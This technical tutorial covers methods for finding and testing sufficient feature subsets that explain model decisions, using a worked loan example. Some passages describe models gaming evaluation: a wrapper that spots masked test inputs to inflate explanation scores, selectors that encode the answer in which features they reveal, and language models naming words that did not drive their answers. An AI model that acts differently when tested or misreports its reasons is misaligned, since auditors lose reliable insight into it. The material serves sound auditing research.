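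For the refused applicant, the first term is again log(1/p), so we can work out which features a perfect INVASE would select. It would choose {A,C} or {B,C} if λ is below 0.51, {C} alone if λ is between 0.51 and 0.69, and no features if λ is higher. Whether the selected subset is sufficient therefore depends on λ. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, note that a good value of λ is hard to find in practice.

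INVASE trains three networks. The selector gives each feature a probability of being kept, and INVASE samples a subset from those probabilities. The predictor sees only the sampled features. INVASE compares its prediction with a baseline network's, which makes the training signal less noisy. Training makes the selector more likely to choose subsets that allow accurate predictions for their size.

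Senetaire and colleagues show that L2X and INVASE, although derived differently, both amount to fitting the same kind of statistical model by maximum likelihood. Both methods fill the missing features with zeros and train a substitute predictor alongside the selector. Even if the substitute can recover the output from the subset, this doesn't show that the original model would produce the same output from it. The selector and substitute can even learn to pass the answer through the choice of features, a leak that a later section examines.

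Neither method guarantees that the features reported for a particular applicant are sufficient or minimal. However, the lender can check sufficiency under a fixed replacement with one run of the original model, by replacing the other features and seeing whether the decision stays the same. If it changes, the lender can use BackSelect for that applicant instead.

### Proving that the output cannot change

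BackSelect shows that the output survives one particular replacement. A formal method proves that it survives every replacement within a stated region. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, define a subset S as sufficient for an input x if

f(x on S; z elsewhere) = f(x), for every z within distance ε of x.

This is the strict condition from the first section, except that the other features can move only a distance ε from their original values. A *verifier*, a program that analyzes the network's weights, can prove that the condition holds by showing that no counterexample exists. Sampling points in the region can't prove it, because the samples could miss a point that changes the output.

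The usual way to find a minimal subset is a loop that removes features and verifies:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its original value.
2. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the output stays the same when this feature and those already freed can all vary.
3. If it does, free the feature. If not, keep it fixed.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

Each feature needs to be tested only once. If freeing a feature could change the output now, it could still do so after we free others, because freeing more features only adds possible counterexamples. Forty features therefore take forty verifier queries. For the same reason, no smaller subset of the result can suffice, so the result is minimal in a stronger sense than BackSelect's.

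The resulting subset still depends on the order in which the loop goes through the features. In alphabetical order, the loan model's loop frees A, keeps B and C, and frees D, which leaves {B,C}. In reverse order, it frees D, keeps C, frees B, and keeps A, which leaves {A,C}.

With longer lists of features, the order can also affect the size of the subset. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues ran the loop on networks trained on nine tabular datasets, two of them about credit (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026). They tried a fixed order and an order based on how sensitive the output was to each feature, then compared both with their own method, which finds the smallest subset for this type of network.

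| Dataset | Fixed order | Sensitivity order | Smallest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 66.3% of features | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 55.2% | 62.3% | 21.1% |

Ordering by sensitivity helped on German Credit and hurt on HELOC. A lender that used either loop would have reported far more features than it needed to, even if every feature passed the minimality test. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that choosing a good order is circular because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

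### What makes proof expensive

Answering a single verifier question is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is harder still, because we need to know whether fixing some subset of a given size keeps the output the same for all values of the other features. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and in the worst case it can take a number of verifier questions that grows exponentially with the number of features.

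*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) recounts earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although it is easy to find a minimal one, meaning a subset that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

Relaxing the requirement so that the output need only stay the same with, say, 95% probability takes away the property that made one turn per feature enough. Suppose a model approves 70% of all loan applicants, including one with a late payment, no debt in collections and a low card balance. If we fix the late payment and draw the other features from the population, the probability of approval falls to 50%. Fixing a true fact about the applicant has made the actual decision less likely, so a subset that fails the test may contain a smaller one that passes. Finding even a minimal subset for a decision tree is then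 NP-hard, as Bassan, Huang and Katz explain.

They also prove that the difficulty disappears if we ask about the average over all inputs instead of one decision. On a fixed dataset, finding a minimal subset for the whole model takes polynomial time, even if the model is a neural network. That may help an auditor describe the model, but it doesn't give an applicant the reasons for one refusal.

Another way to make proof practical is to restrict the model. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues study neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. Suppose an applicant's total is 3 points above the cutoff, and four features could lower it by at most 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 4 points within the region. We can free the first three, which together lower it by at most 2.7, but must fix the fourth. Sorting features by their worst effect in this way gives the smallest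 sufficient subset. After sorting, the number of verifier queries their algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

The loan model isn't of this kind, because the effect of a late payment depends on the card balance. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing even small groups of features to interact makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again. Their method avoids this difficulty when the interactions fall into small separate groups, and its results are in the last column of the table above. It averaged 216 seconds per German Credit explanation and 710 seconds per HELOC explanation. The loops took between 27 and 54 minutes on the same datasets.

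### The networks that formal methods can handle

FAME targets ordinary image networks, where checking each pixel separately would take too long. Freeing many pixels at once is faster, but pixels that can each vary alone without changing the output might change it when they vary together. In the loan model, we can free either the late payment or the debt in collections, but freeing both could overturn the refusal. FAME calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of varying a batch of pixels, and frees the batch only if that limit is too small to change the output.

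Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, the strongest earlier method, on four networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. On a convolutional digit network, FAME kept an average of 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, while VeriX+ kept 160 and took 57 seconds. On a similar traffic-sign network, FAME kept 322 pixels instead of 338 and took 7 seconds instead of 185. But on a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's subsets were larger than those of VeriX+.

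FAME's upper limits overestimate the possible damage, so it may keep pixels that it could have freed. Finishing the digit explanations with an exact verifier reduced their average size from 122 pixels to 114, but raised the total time to 34 seconds. The largest network in the study was ResNet-2B, a residual network that classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Boumazouza and colleagues believe theirs are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, and describe exact methods alone as intractable at that scale.

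The size of the region also limits what a proof shows. In the digit experiments, ε was 0.05, so each freed pixel could change by only 5% of the range from black to white. The proof doesn't show that the network would still recognise the digit if the freed pixels were blank. A very small region can make every feature look dispensable. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest subsets that Refaeli and colleagues found contained an average of 1.6% of the features. If they used the standard version, which has 30 features, that is about half a feature per case, so at least half of the explanations must have been empty. A model can use its inputs and still have an empty explanation, which means only that no change within the region can alter the prediction.

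### Fitting a sparse linear model instead

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also explains one decision with a short list of features. As Chen, Song and colleagues describe it, LIME draws random inputs near the one to be explained, runs the model on them, and fits a sparse linear model to the outputs. The explanation is the list of features in the linear model, with their weights. LIME does not choose these features to be a sufficient subset.

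We can do this by hand for the loan model. If we try all sixteen combinations of features and give them equal weight, the best linear fit is

output ≈ −0.25 + 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.75C.

This correctly gives 1 for the applicant with all four features. But because a weighted sum can't represent "A or B", it gives 0.5 for someone with only a high card balance, whom the model would approve. If we allow only two features, LIME returns C and either A or B, depending on the tie-break. If we allow only one, it returns C, although a high card balance alone isn't enough for a refusal.

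LIME's explanation is sparse because we limit the number of features in its linear fit. The loan model relies on three features whatever limit we set, and a model that relies on all forty of its features would still get a three-feature explanation if the limit were three. BackSelect can also return a short list for a model that relies on many features, but only if the model itself produces the same decision from that list, which LIME doesn't test.

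We can add the test afterwards. In the beer review experiment, Carter and colleagues added words in order of their LIME weights until the output reached the threshold. The median subset was 7.2% of the review, almost twice as large as BackSelect's, and the largest was 84%. LIME's weights can still be useful because, unlike a subset, they show the direction and rough size of each feature's effect near one input.

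### Choosing a procedure

For a model with tens of features, BackSelect is the natural first choice. It needs only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the weights. The 820 runs take little time for most tabular models. The auditor should record the tie-breaking rule and repeat the search with other rules.

Searching a 1,000-word document takes 500,500 model runs, which may be too many for a large language model with a fee for each run. Treating 50 passages as the features reduces this to 1,275 runs, but the explanation then shows only which passages were enough to preserve the output. A trained selector makes sense when there are many similar inputs to explain and enough resources to train it, provided that each subset it proposes is checked by running the original model on it.

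Formal methods are worth the effort when an unexpected combination of values could do serious harm and the developer can give the verifier the network's weights. If the network is too large to run the verifier repeatedly, the developer can still find a subset with BackSelect and check it with a single verifier query. An organisation that routinely needs proofs would do better to choose an additive model, or one with few interactions, before training.

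## Testing the subset by keeping only it and by deleting it

A selector or a linear fit can produce a subset without running the original model on it, and even BackSelect tests only whether the subset is enough. For a fuller check, we keep only the selected subset and see whether the output is preserved, then restore everything, delete the subset and see whether the output changes.

### The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

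DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer, turned these two checks into scores. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted answer on the full input x. If r is the selected words and x∖r is the input without them, then

sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x∖r).

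In both formulas, m still refers to the answer the model predicted on the full input. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone keep the probability up, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the probability falls without them. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means removing the words that supposedly explained the answer raised its probability.

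For the loan applicant with all four features, m(x) is 1. With zeros as replacements, the scores are as follows.

| Selected subset | Output if we keep only it | Output if we delete it | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A,C} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {B,C} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A,B,C,D} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {D} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

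The first three subsets get perfect scores, so an auditor who tests {A,C} learns nothing about the rival explanation {B,C}. Listing every feature in the file doesn't lower the score either, even though that list explains nothing and includes a feature the model never uses.

A subset can also pass the deletion test because of only one of its features. Deleting {A,C} overturns the refusal, but only because C is in it, since deleting A alone changes nothing. The last two rows show that a feature can also score badly when the model uses it. A and D both get the worst possible scores, although the model relies on A and ignores D.

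Some of this changes when the removal rule uses independent draws. Deleting {A,C} then leaves an average output of 0.5, for a comprehensiveness score of 0.5. Deleting {A,B,C} leaves 0.3, for a score of 0.7. The higher score suggests that {A,C} left something out. But {A,B,C,D} also scores 0.7, and C alone scores 0.5, like {A,C}, so the test still doesn't show which members of a subset contributed.

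### Controlling for length

Longer explanations have an advantage on both tests, so comparisons need to hold length constant. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues select as many top-ranked words as people marked per example, on average, in that dataset. They also offer a version of each test that averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that it doesn't depend on one cutoff.

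We can imitate this on the loan model by ranking the features and scoring the top one, two and three. The ranking C, A, B, D has sufficiency scores of 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33, and a comprehensiveness score of 1 at every cutoff. Moving D to second place raises the average sufficiency score to 0.67, so averaging does penalise that padding. Putting D third, ahead of B, gives the same scores as the first ranking. Once the list includes C and A, which are enough to produce the refusal, the test can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one it doesn't.

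Length is harder to control when explanations come in different forms. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared methods that list single words with methods that list pairs of phrases in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. Because one pair can contain many words, they gave every method the same number of distinct words. Single words then did better on the deletion test, while pairs of phrases did better on the keep-only test. A later section discusses this kind of conflict.

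### What counts as a good score

Random words can get a sufficiency score near zero, the score expected of a perfect subset. DeYoung and colleagues gave words random importance scores and got an average sufficiency score of −0.026 on a dataset of clinical trial reports and 0.005 on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The models did poorly on both tasks, and their confidence barely depended on which words they were given.

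On film reviews, where the model was right about 97% of the time, random words scored 0.330 for sufficiency and 0.058 for comprehensiveness. LIME's words scored 0.093 and 0.187, better on both. But on a dataset of sentence pairs, words chosen by the model's attention weights scored worse on sufficiency than random words (0.583 against 0.487). A score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a random subset of the same size on the same model.

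Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, suggest a more modest reading of the sufficiency score. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets with human-labelled words, then compared each model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the labelled words alone. One film review contains the phrase "the greatest family-oriented", and the model was more confident that the review was positive when given only those words, so the rest of the sentence had lowered its confidence.

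Kamp and colleagues conclude that the sufficiency score measures the effect of the words left out. A score close to zero can therefore hide effects that cancel. Suppose one word outside the subset raises the model's confidence by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. Removing both changes nothing, so the subset gets a perfect score even though the model uses both words. Kamp and colleagues also found that a good sufficiency score didn't predict whether training a model to attend to the labelled words would improve its accuracy.

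### Questions cut to one or two words

Some subsets pass the keep-only test and still look absurd. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Estimate how much the model's confidence would fall without each word.
2. Remove the word with the smallest estimated effect.
3. Repeat for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

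Feng and colleagues also kept several candidate sentences at each step, which helped them find the shortest version that preserved the answer. They tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by finding a phrase in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

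The remaining text averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. One SQuAD question asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on. The model gave the correct answer with a confidence of 0.78, and it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the single word "did".

Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, either in full or reduced. The workers could not match the model on the reduced examples.

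| Task | People's accuracy on full inputs | On reduced inputs | On reduced inputs after fine-tuning the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The SQuAD figures include partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, and the other figures are percentages. When the workers compared a reduced question with one randomly cut to the same length, their preferences were close to evenly split, except on VQA, where 62% preferred the reduced question.

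The subset that preserved the answer was the word "did" together with the whole paragraph. A paragraph about what Tesla did with some money has few phrases that could be the answer to any question, so it would be wrong to say that the model found the answer in "did" alone.

In another example, a paragraph says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. Input reduction removed the word "Broncos" first. Without it, no person could tell which team the question meant, but the model kept giving the Broncos' location with about the same confidence. The model may never have used the team's name, or it may have used the name when there was one and fallen back on a default when there wasn't. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help to separate these explanations, because the new question is as natural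 as the old one and has a different answer.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The models' training had not taught them to give fragments low confidence. To test a remedy, the researchers fine-tuned each model to keep predicting correctly on normal examples while spreading its probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced ones. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed, rising from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and staying within 0.1 points on the other two tasks. But the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, and the Tesla question was now cut only to "spend Astor money on ?".

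That result is a reason to doubt that a minimal subset shows how a model handles normal questions. The two versions of the model were about equally accurate on complete questions, yet one needed about twice as many words to keep its answer. Much of that difference must come from how they respond to fragments. But fine-tuning may also have changed how the model handles complete questions, even though its accuracy stayed about the same.

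Some of the reduced inputs did reflect patterns in the data. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance if the three labels were equally likely. Feng and colleagues note that SNLI's second sentences contain enough clues for a model to learn the task without seeing the first sentence. A single word like "dancing" might therefore be real evidence for a label in this dataset.

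### Classifying an image from 5% of its pixels

Carter, Jain and two colleagues, who had designed BackSelect, later ran it on image classifiers and examined both explanations in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021). They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 1,024 pixels each. For every test image that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, they searched for a minimal subset of pixels that kept the confidence at 99% or more. They replaced each removed pixel with the average colour.

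The subsets covered an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 25 pixels, and look like scattered dots. The networks were slightly more confident on the top 5% of pixels than on complete images.

Carter and colleagues then made two sparse copies of the whole dataset. One kept the 5% of pixels in each image that BackSelect removed last, and the other kept a random 5%. They tested the original networks on both copies and trained new networks from scratch on each. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels. ImageNet images are far larger, at 89,401 pixels each, and BackSelect would need about 4 billion runs of the network per image, so they used a faster version that ranks all the pixels with a single gradient calculation and removes 100 at a time.

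The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. The ImageNet results come from the tables in the *Supplementary Material* by Carter, Jain and colleagues.

| Network | Original, full images | Original, selected pixels | Original, random pixels | Retrained on selected pixels | Retrained on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
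| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 77.2 | 73.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 76.1 | 45.1 | 0.3 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Four people classified 100 of the CIFAR-10 images with different fractions of the pixels showing. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people get about 94% of complete images right.

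The ImageNet subsets often contained no part of the object. For a photograph of a pizza, the pixels were along the edge of the plate and on the table behind it. For a traffic light, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They suggest that such a network could fail on images of other round things on tables, or of traffic lights against a different background.

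### Relying on the pixels or reacting to the mask

The pixels pass the keep-only test whether or not the network recognises pizzas by the rims of plates. If it does, the explanation is accurate and reveals a serious fault in the network. If it recognises them in some other way, and responds oddly when most of an image is a flat colour because such inputs are unlike its training data, as described in an earlier section, the explanation applies only to the masked image.

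Carter and colleagues favour the first view, and their main evidence is retraining. A ResNet20 trained from scratch on the selected pixels classified 92.5% of the test images correctly from 5% of their pixels, compared with 50.3% for one trained on random pixels. If the selected pixels were useful only because of a quirk in the original network, a new network should not be able to learn the classes from them. Networks did just as well when they were trained on pixels selected by a network with a different architecture.

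This is good evidence that the sparse images contain information about the class, but weaker evidence that the information was in the pixels' colours. Each test image kept the pixels that best preserved the original network's prediction, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal that prediction to the retrained networks. Their accuracy is very close to the original's, which such a leak could explain. The next section examines this problem.

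Results with random pixels also weaken the evidence on ImageNet. As in the ROAR experiments, retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost to masking. When only a random 10% of the pixels were kept, retraining raised Inception v3's accuracy from 0.8% to 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% it reached when retrained on the selected pixels. Since the original network did so badly on randomly masked images, it could also be too confident on images masked in another way.

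The retrained networks were also poor evidence about the original ones. When Carter and colleagues gave full images to the CIFAR-10 networks trained on selected pixels, accuracy fell to about 21% for both ResNets and 42% for VGG16. They acknowledge that such networks may rely on different features from those trained on full images.

They also checked whether ordinary overconfidence could be the cause by rescaling each network's confidence to match its accuracy and searching again. The average subset grew from 2.36% to 2.94% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.53% to 3.54% for ResNet18, still far too small for a person to recognise anything. The VGG16 result is weak evidence because only 23 images still reached 99% confidence. However, Feng and colleagues point out that this rescaling adjusts all confidences together, so it doesn't correct overconfidence on particular unusual inputs, such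 as an image that is 97% blank.

Other results fit the second view better. The pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of the search's tie-breaking rule. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random instead, the cluster moved towards the centre, though the network had not changed. The original cluster is therefore not evidence that the network relies on the bottom edge. The subsets also failed to work for other networks, even ones with the same design and training data.

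The experiments show that about 25 pixels on a plain background are enough for these networks to classify an image. This matters to a developer whose camera may get dirty or lose part of its picture. To show that a network relies on those pixels in a complete photograph, we would have to change them there and see whether the prediction changes. Neither the high confidence nor the retraining tests this. For the pizza, a natural version of this test would be to put it on a square plate.

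The strangeness of the subsets is not evidence for either view, because a faithful explanation need not look sensible.

Carter and colleagues also tried two ways to make the networks depend on more of the image. Averaging the predictions of several networks increased accuracy and the size of the subsets. Dropping a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing also produced larger subsets. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 1.5 points on normal images but raised it by 6 points on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones, which is some evidence that networks with larger subsets are more robust.

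### Raising the scores without changing the explanation

If the scores depend on how a model treats masked inputs, someone who controls the model can change the scores by changing only that. A little algebra shows how much room there is. Subtracting the sufficiency score from the comprehensiveness score gives

[m(x) − m(x∖r)] − [m(x) − m(r)] = m(r) − m(x∖r).

The model's confidence on the real input, m(x), cancels out, so the combined result depends only on two inputs that no user would submit: the subset alone and the input with the subset deleted.

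Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this with a wrapper around an existing text classifier. They trained a second model to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the selected words, or was missing them. In the last two cases it also had to say which label the explanation was for. The wrapper then did one of three things:

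- It passed a complete text to the original classifier and returned the result unchanged.
- For selected words alone, it returned a confidence of 1 in the label they explained.
- For a text without its selected words, it returned a confidence of 0 in that label.

The complete texts kept their predictions and their explanations, so for a user nothing was different. On film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation, the scores changed as follows. (Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign. The table uses ERASER's, so lower is better.)

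| Source of the selected words | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

Sufficiency had little room to improve, because the original classifier was already 86% confident on the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness had much more room, because the classifier was still 78% confident without those words. The most damaging result is in the last row, where random words in the wrapped model scored better on both measures than any of the three real methods did in the original model. The detector was right only about 85% to 94% of the time on these reviews, so even a crude detector is enough to produce these scores.

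The new scores are correct, because deleting the selected words does destroy the wrapped model's confidence. But this doesn't show that the words matter in the same way when the text is complete. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores aren't suitable as benchmarks, because a developer can improve them without improving any explanation.

A lender facing an audit would have a motive to do this, but a model can come to behave the same way without anyone intending it. Training on masked copies, which Hase and colleagues recommend for other reasons, also changes how a model treats masked inputs, so the scores of two models trained differently are not directly comparable. An auditor who suspects manipulation can use replacements that look like real data. A loan file in which one real applicant's card balance has replaced another's would be much harder for a wrapper to detect than a review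 with 90% of its words missing.

### Asking a language model which words mattered

Instead of searching for the words that decided a language model's answer, a user can ask the model to name them. The reply is also a selected subset, so the same test applies. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested two Tulu-2 models, which are versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. The models judged the sentiment of a short message, compared two sentences, and sorted news stories by topic. The researchers asked each model either to name the most important word or to rewrite the text with that word blacked out. In a fresh session, they gave the model the text with the word replaced by a "redacted" marker, and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed.

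Between 10% and 32% of the one-word explanations passed, depending on the model, the task and the form of the request. Doi and colleagues then measured which word's removal lowered the model's confidence most, and trained the model to report that word. The pass rate rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. For the smaller model on sentiment, it rose from 12% to 30% when the model named the word. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, did not generally raise the pass rate, so the gain came from learning which word to report.

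These rates are low partly because of the test itself. On a sample of sentiment messages, even the word with the largest measured effect changed the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time. With two possible labels, that word is the most likely to change the answer, so 34% is about the highest score any one-word explanation could get on that sample. The trained model's 30% is close to that limit.

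Words that can stand in for each other, like the late payment and the debt in the loan model, also lower the pass rate. Suppose a review calls a film "dreadful" and "tedious". A language model may well be using "dreadful", but if we remove that word, "tedious" still makes the review negative. Deleting a word the model uses may therefore leave the answer unchanged, though a changed answer is good evidence that the word mattered.

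Allowing more words makes the test easier to pass, and a model that lists the entire message will pass almost every time. Doi and colleagues therefore kept only one-word explanations in most experiments. When they let the models list as many sentiment words as they liked, the smaller model's pass rate rose from 22% to 45% with training, but this gain is harder to interpret unless the lists are equally long.

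*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of this kind don't suit language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. Its answers can also change because of a missing comma, or because the prompt asks for an explanation, so a change after a redaction may have nothing to do with the redacted word. The model may refuse to answer when the text is full of gaps, or it may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. The paper cites work in which language models kept predicting a sentiment after every emotional word had been removed, much as the SQuAD model kept answering without a question.

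Better controls can address the first three objections without replacing the test. A researcher can run each version many times, redact random words of the same kind for comparison, and count refusals separately from changed answers. If redacting the named word changes the answer in 30% of cases and redacting a random word does so in 25%, the result is very weak evidence for the explanation.

*From Plausible to Actionable* concedes that the last objection actually supports the test. If a model's explanation cites certain words as the basis for its answer, but the answer stays the same without them because the model never needed the text, then the explanation was wrong and should fail. However, the answer could also stay the same because another word in the text stands in for the deleted ones. Redacting the whole text helps distinguish these cases, because if the answer still doesn't change,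 the model doesn't need any of the words.

### Keeping the answer or keeping the probabilities

Language models often write out several steps of reasoning before they answer, and those steps can also be the features. We keep some of the steps, delete the rest, make the model answer at once, and look for the smallest set that preserves its answer. Suppose a language model that handles loan applications writes four steps:

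1. The applicant has a late payment.
2. The applicant also has a debt in collections.
3. The card balance is high, and either problem together with a high balance means a refusal.
4. So the application should be refused.

Keeping only step 4 would almost certainly preserve the refusal, and no smaller subset could unless the model refuses without any reasoning. But the explanation "it refused because it had concluded that it should refuse" is useless. The deletion test helps somewhat to rule it out, because the model would probably still refuse if we deleted step 4 and kept the first three. As with the late payment and the debt, though, this doesn't tell us whether the model used step 4 when all four steps were present.

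The result also depends on what we require the steps to preserve. Suppose the model can refuse, approve or refer the case to a member of staff, and that two sets of steps, S and T, give these probabilities:

| Steps kept | Refuse | Refer | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| S | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| T | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If we require only that the most likely answer stay the same, both sets pass. The sufficiency score depends on the probability of refusal, and it is 0.2 for S and a perfect 0 for T. But keeping only T changes the most likely alternative to refusal from referring the applicant to a person to approving the loan. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which INVASE uses to compare whole sets of probabilities, ranks S as better, with 0.21 for S and 0.58 for T.

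Any set of steps that preserves all the probabilities exactly also preserves the answer, but a set can preserve the answer while changing the probabilities. The smallest set that preserves the answer can therefore never be larger than the smallest set that preserves the probabilities, and it may be much smaller. A set may be small only because the requirement was weak, even though its size makes it look like a more impressive explanation.

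The difference matters in practice when a language model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, as many do. With all its steps, this model would refuse 60 of 100 identical applicants and approve 5. With only the steps in S, it would refuse 40 and approve 30. Explaining why the model treats such applicants as it does would require a set of steps that preserves all three numbers.

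## Checking whether the choice of features gives away the answer

Suppose the lender trains a selector for the loan model, together with a predictor that has to reproduce each decision from what the selector shows. The selector shows only the entry for debts in collections (B) when the model refuses an applicant, and only the entry for automatic payments (D) when it approves one. The predictor matches every decision by outputting "refuse" when it receives B and "approve" when it receives D, regardless of what the entries contain.

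For two-thirds of the refused applicants, the explanation shows only the entry for debt in collections, even though they have no such debt. This is an example of *encoding*, where the choice of which features to show carries information about the answer beyond what their values carry.

We can expose the trick by giving the same explanations to a predictor trained on the population of applicants rather than on the selector's choices. If B is present, the model refuses whenever the card balance is high. Half of such applicants have a high balance, so this predictor gives refusal a probability of 0.5. If B is absent, a refusal requires both a late payment and a high balance, so the probability is 0.25. The predictor trained alongside the selector gave refusal a probability of 1 in both cases, and the difference came entirely from the choice to show B.

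Running the loan model on the subset also exposes the trick. When the other features are set to zero, B alone never produces a refusal, so every refused applicant fails the keep-only test. Every approved applicant passes, because the model approves even a file of zeros. Reporting only the overall pass rate of 70% would hide this difference.

### Selectors and predictors trained together

L2X and INVASE both train a selector and a predictor together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this permits encoding. An earlier section used the probability of refusal given the values shown to work out what a perfect selector would choose. A predictor trained alongside the selector instead learns the probability of refusal given both those values and the fact that this selector chose to show them.

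The training objective can favour encoding the answer in the choice of features. INVASE adds a penalty of λ for each feature shown, so the penalty is 2λ for {A,C} but only λ for B alone, and the jointly trained predictor is right either way. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best-scoring selector under such a penalty shows at most one feature. The choice can also encode probabilities. There are 821 ways to show at most two of forty features, enough to encode a probability of refusal in steps of about 0.12 percentage points.

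To detect encoding, they propose EVAL-X, a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. In each training example, a separate coin flip determines whether each feature is hidden. The flips are independent of the input, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about it, and the predictor has to use the values of the visible features. EVAL-X is the kind of surrogate described in an earlier section, and it can be trained to predict either the true labels or a model's outputs. For an audit of a finished model, EVAL-X should predict the outputs.

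REAL-X, their selection method, trains its own predictor in the same way and then trains the selector to choose features from which that predictor predicts well. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code in which the choice of features gives away the answer. For comparison, they built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together.

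They tested the four methods on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. For each method they chose the sparsest setting that kept accuracy within five points of a model trained on complete images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly from the selected pixels.

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
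|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on the digits using a single pixel of each image. No single pixel's brightness can identify a digit that reliably, and EVAL-X barely beat guessing among the ten digits from the same pixels. On the X-rays, the three jointly trained methods were also close to chance under EVAL-X.

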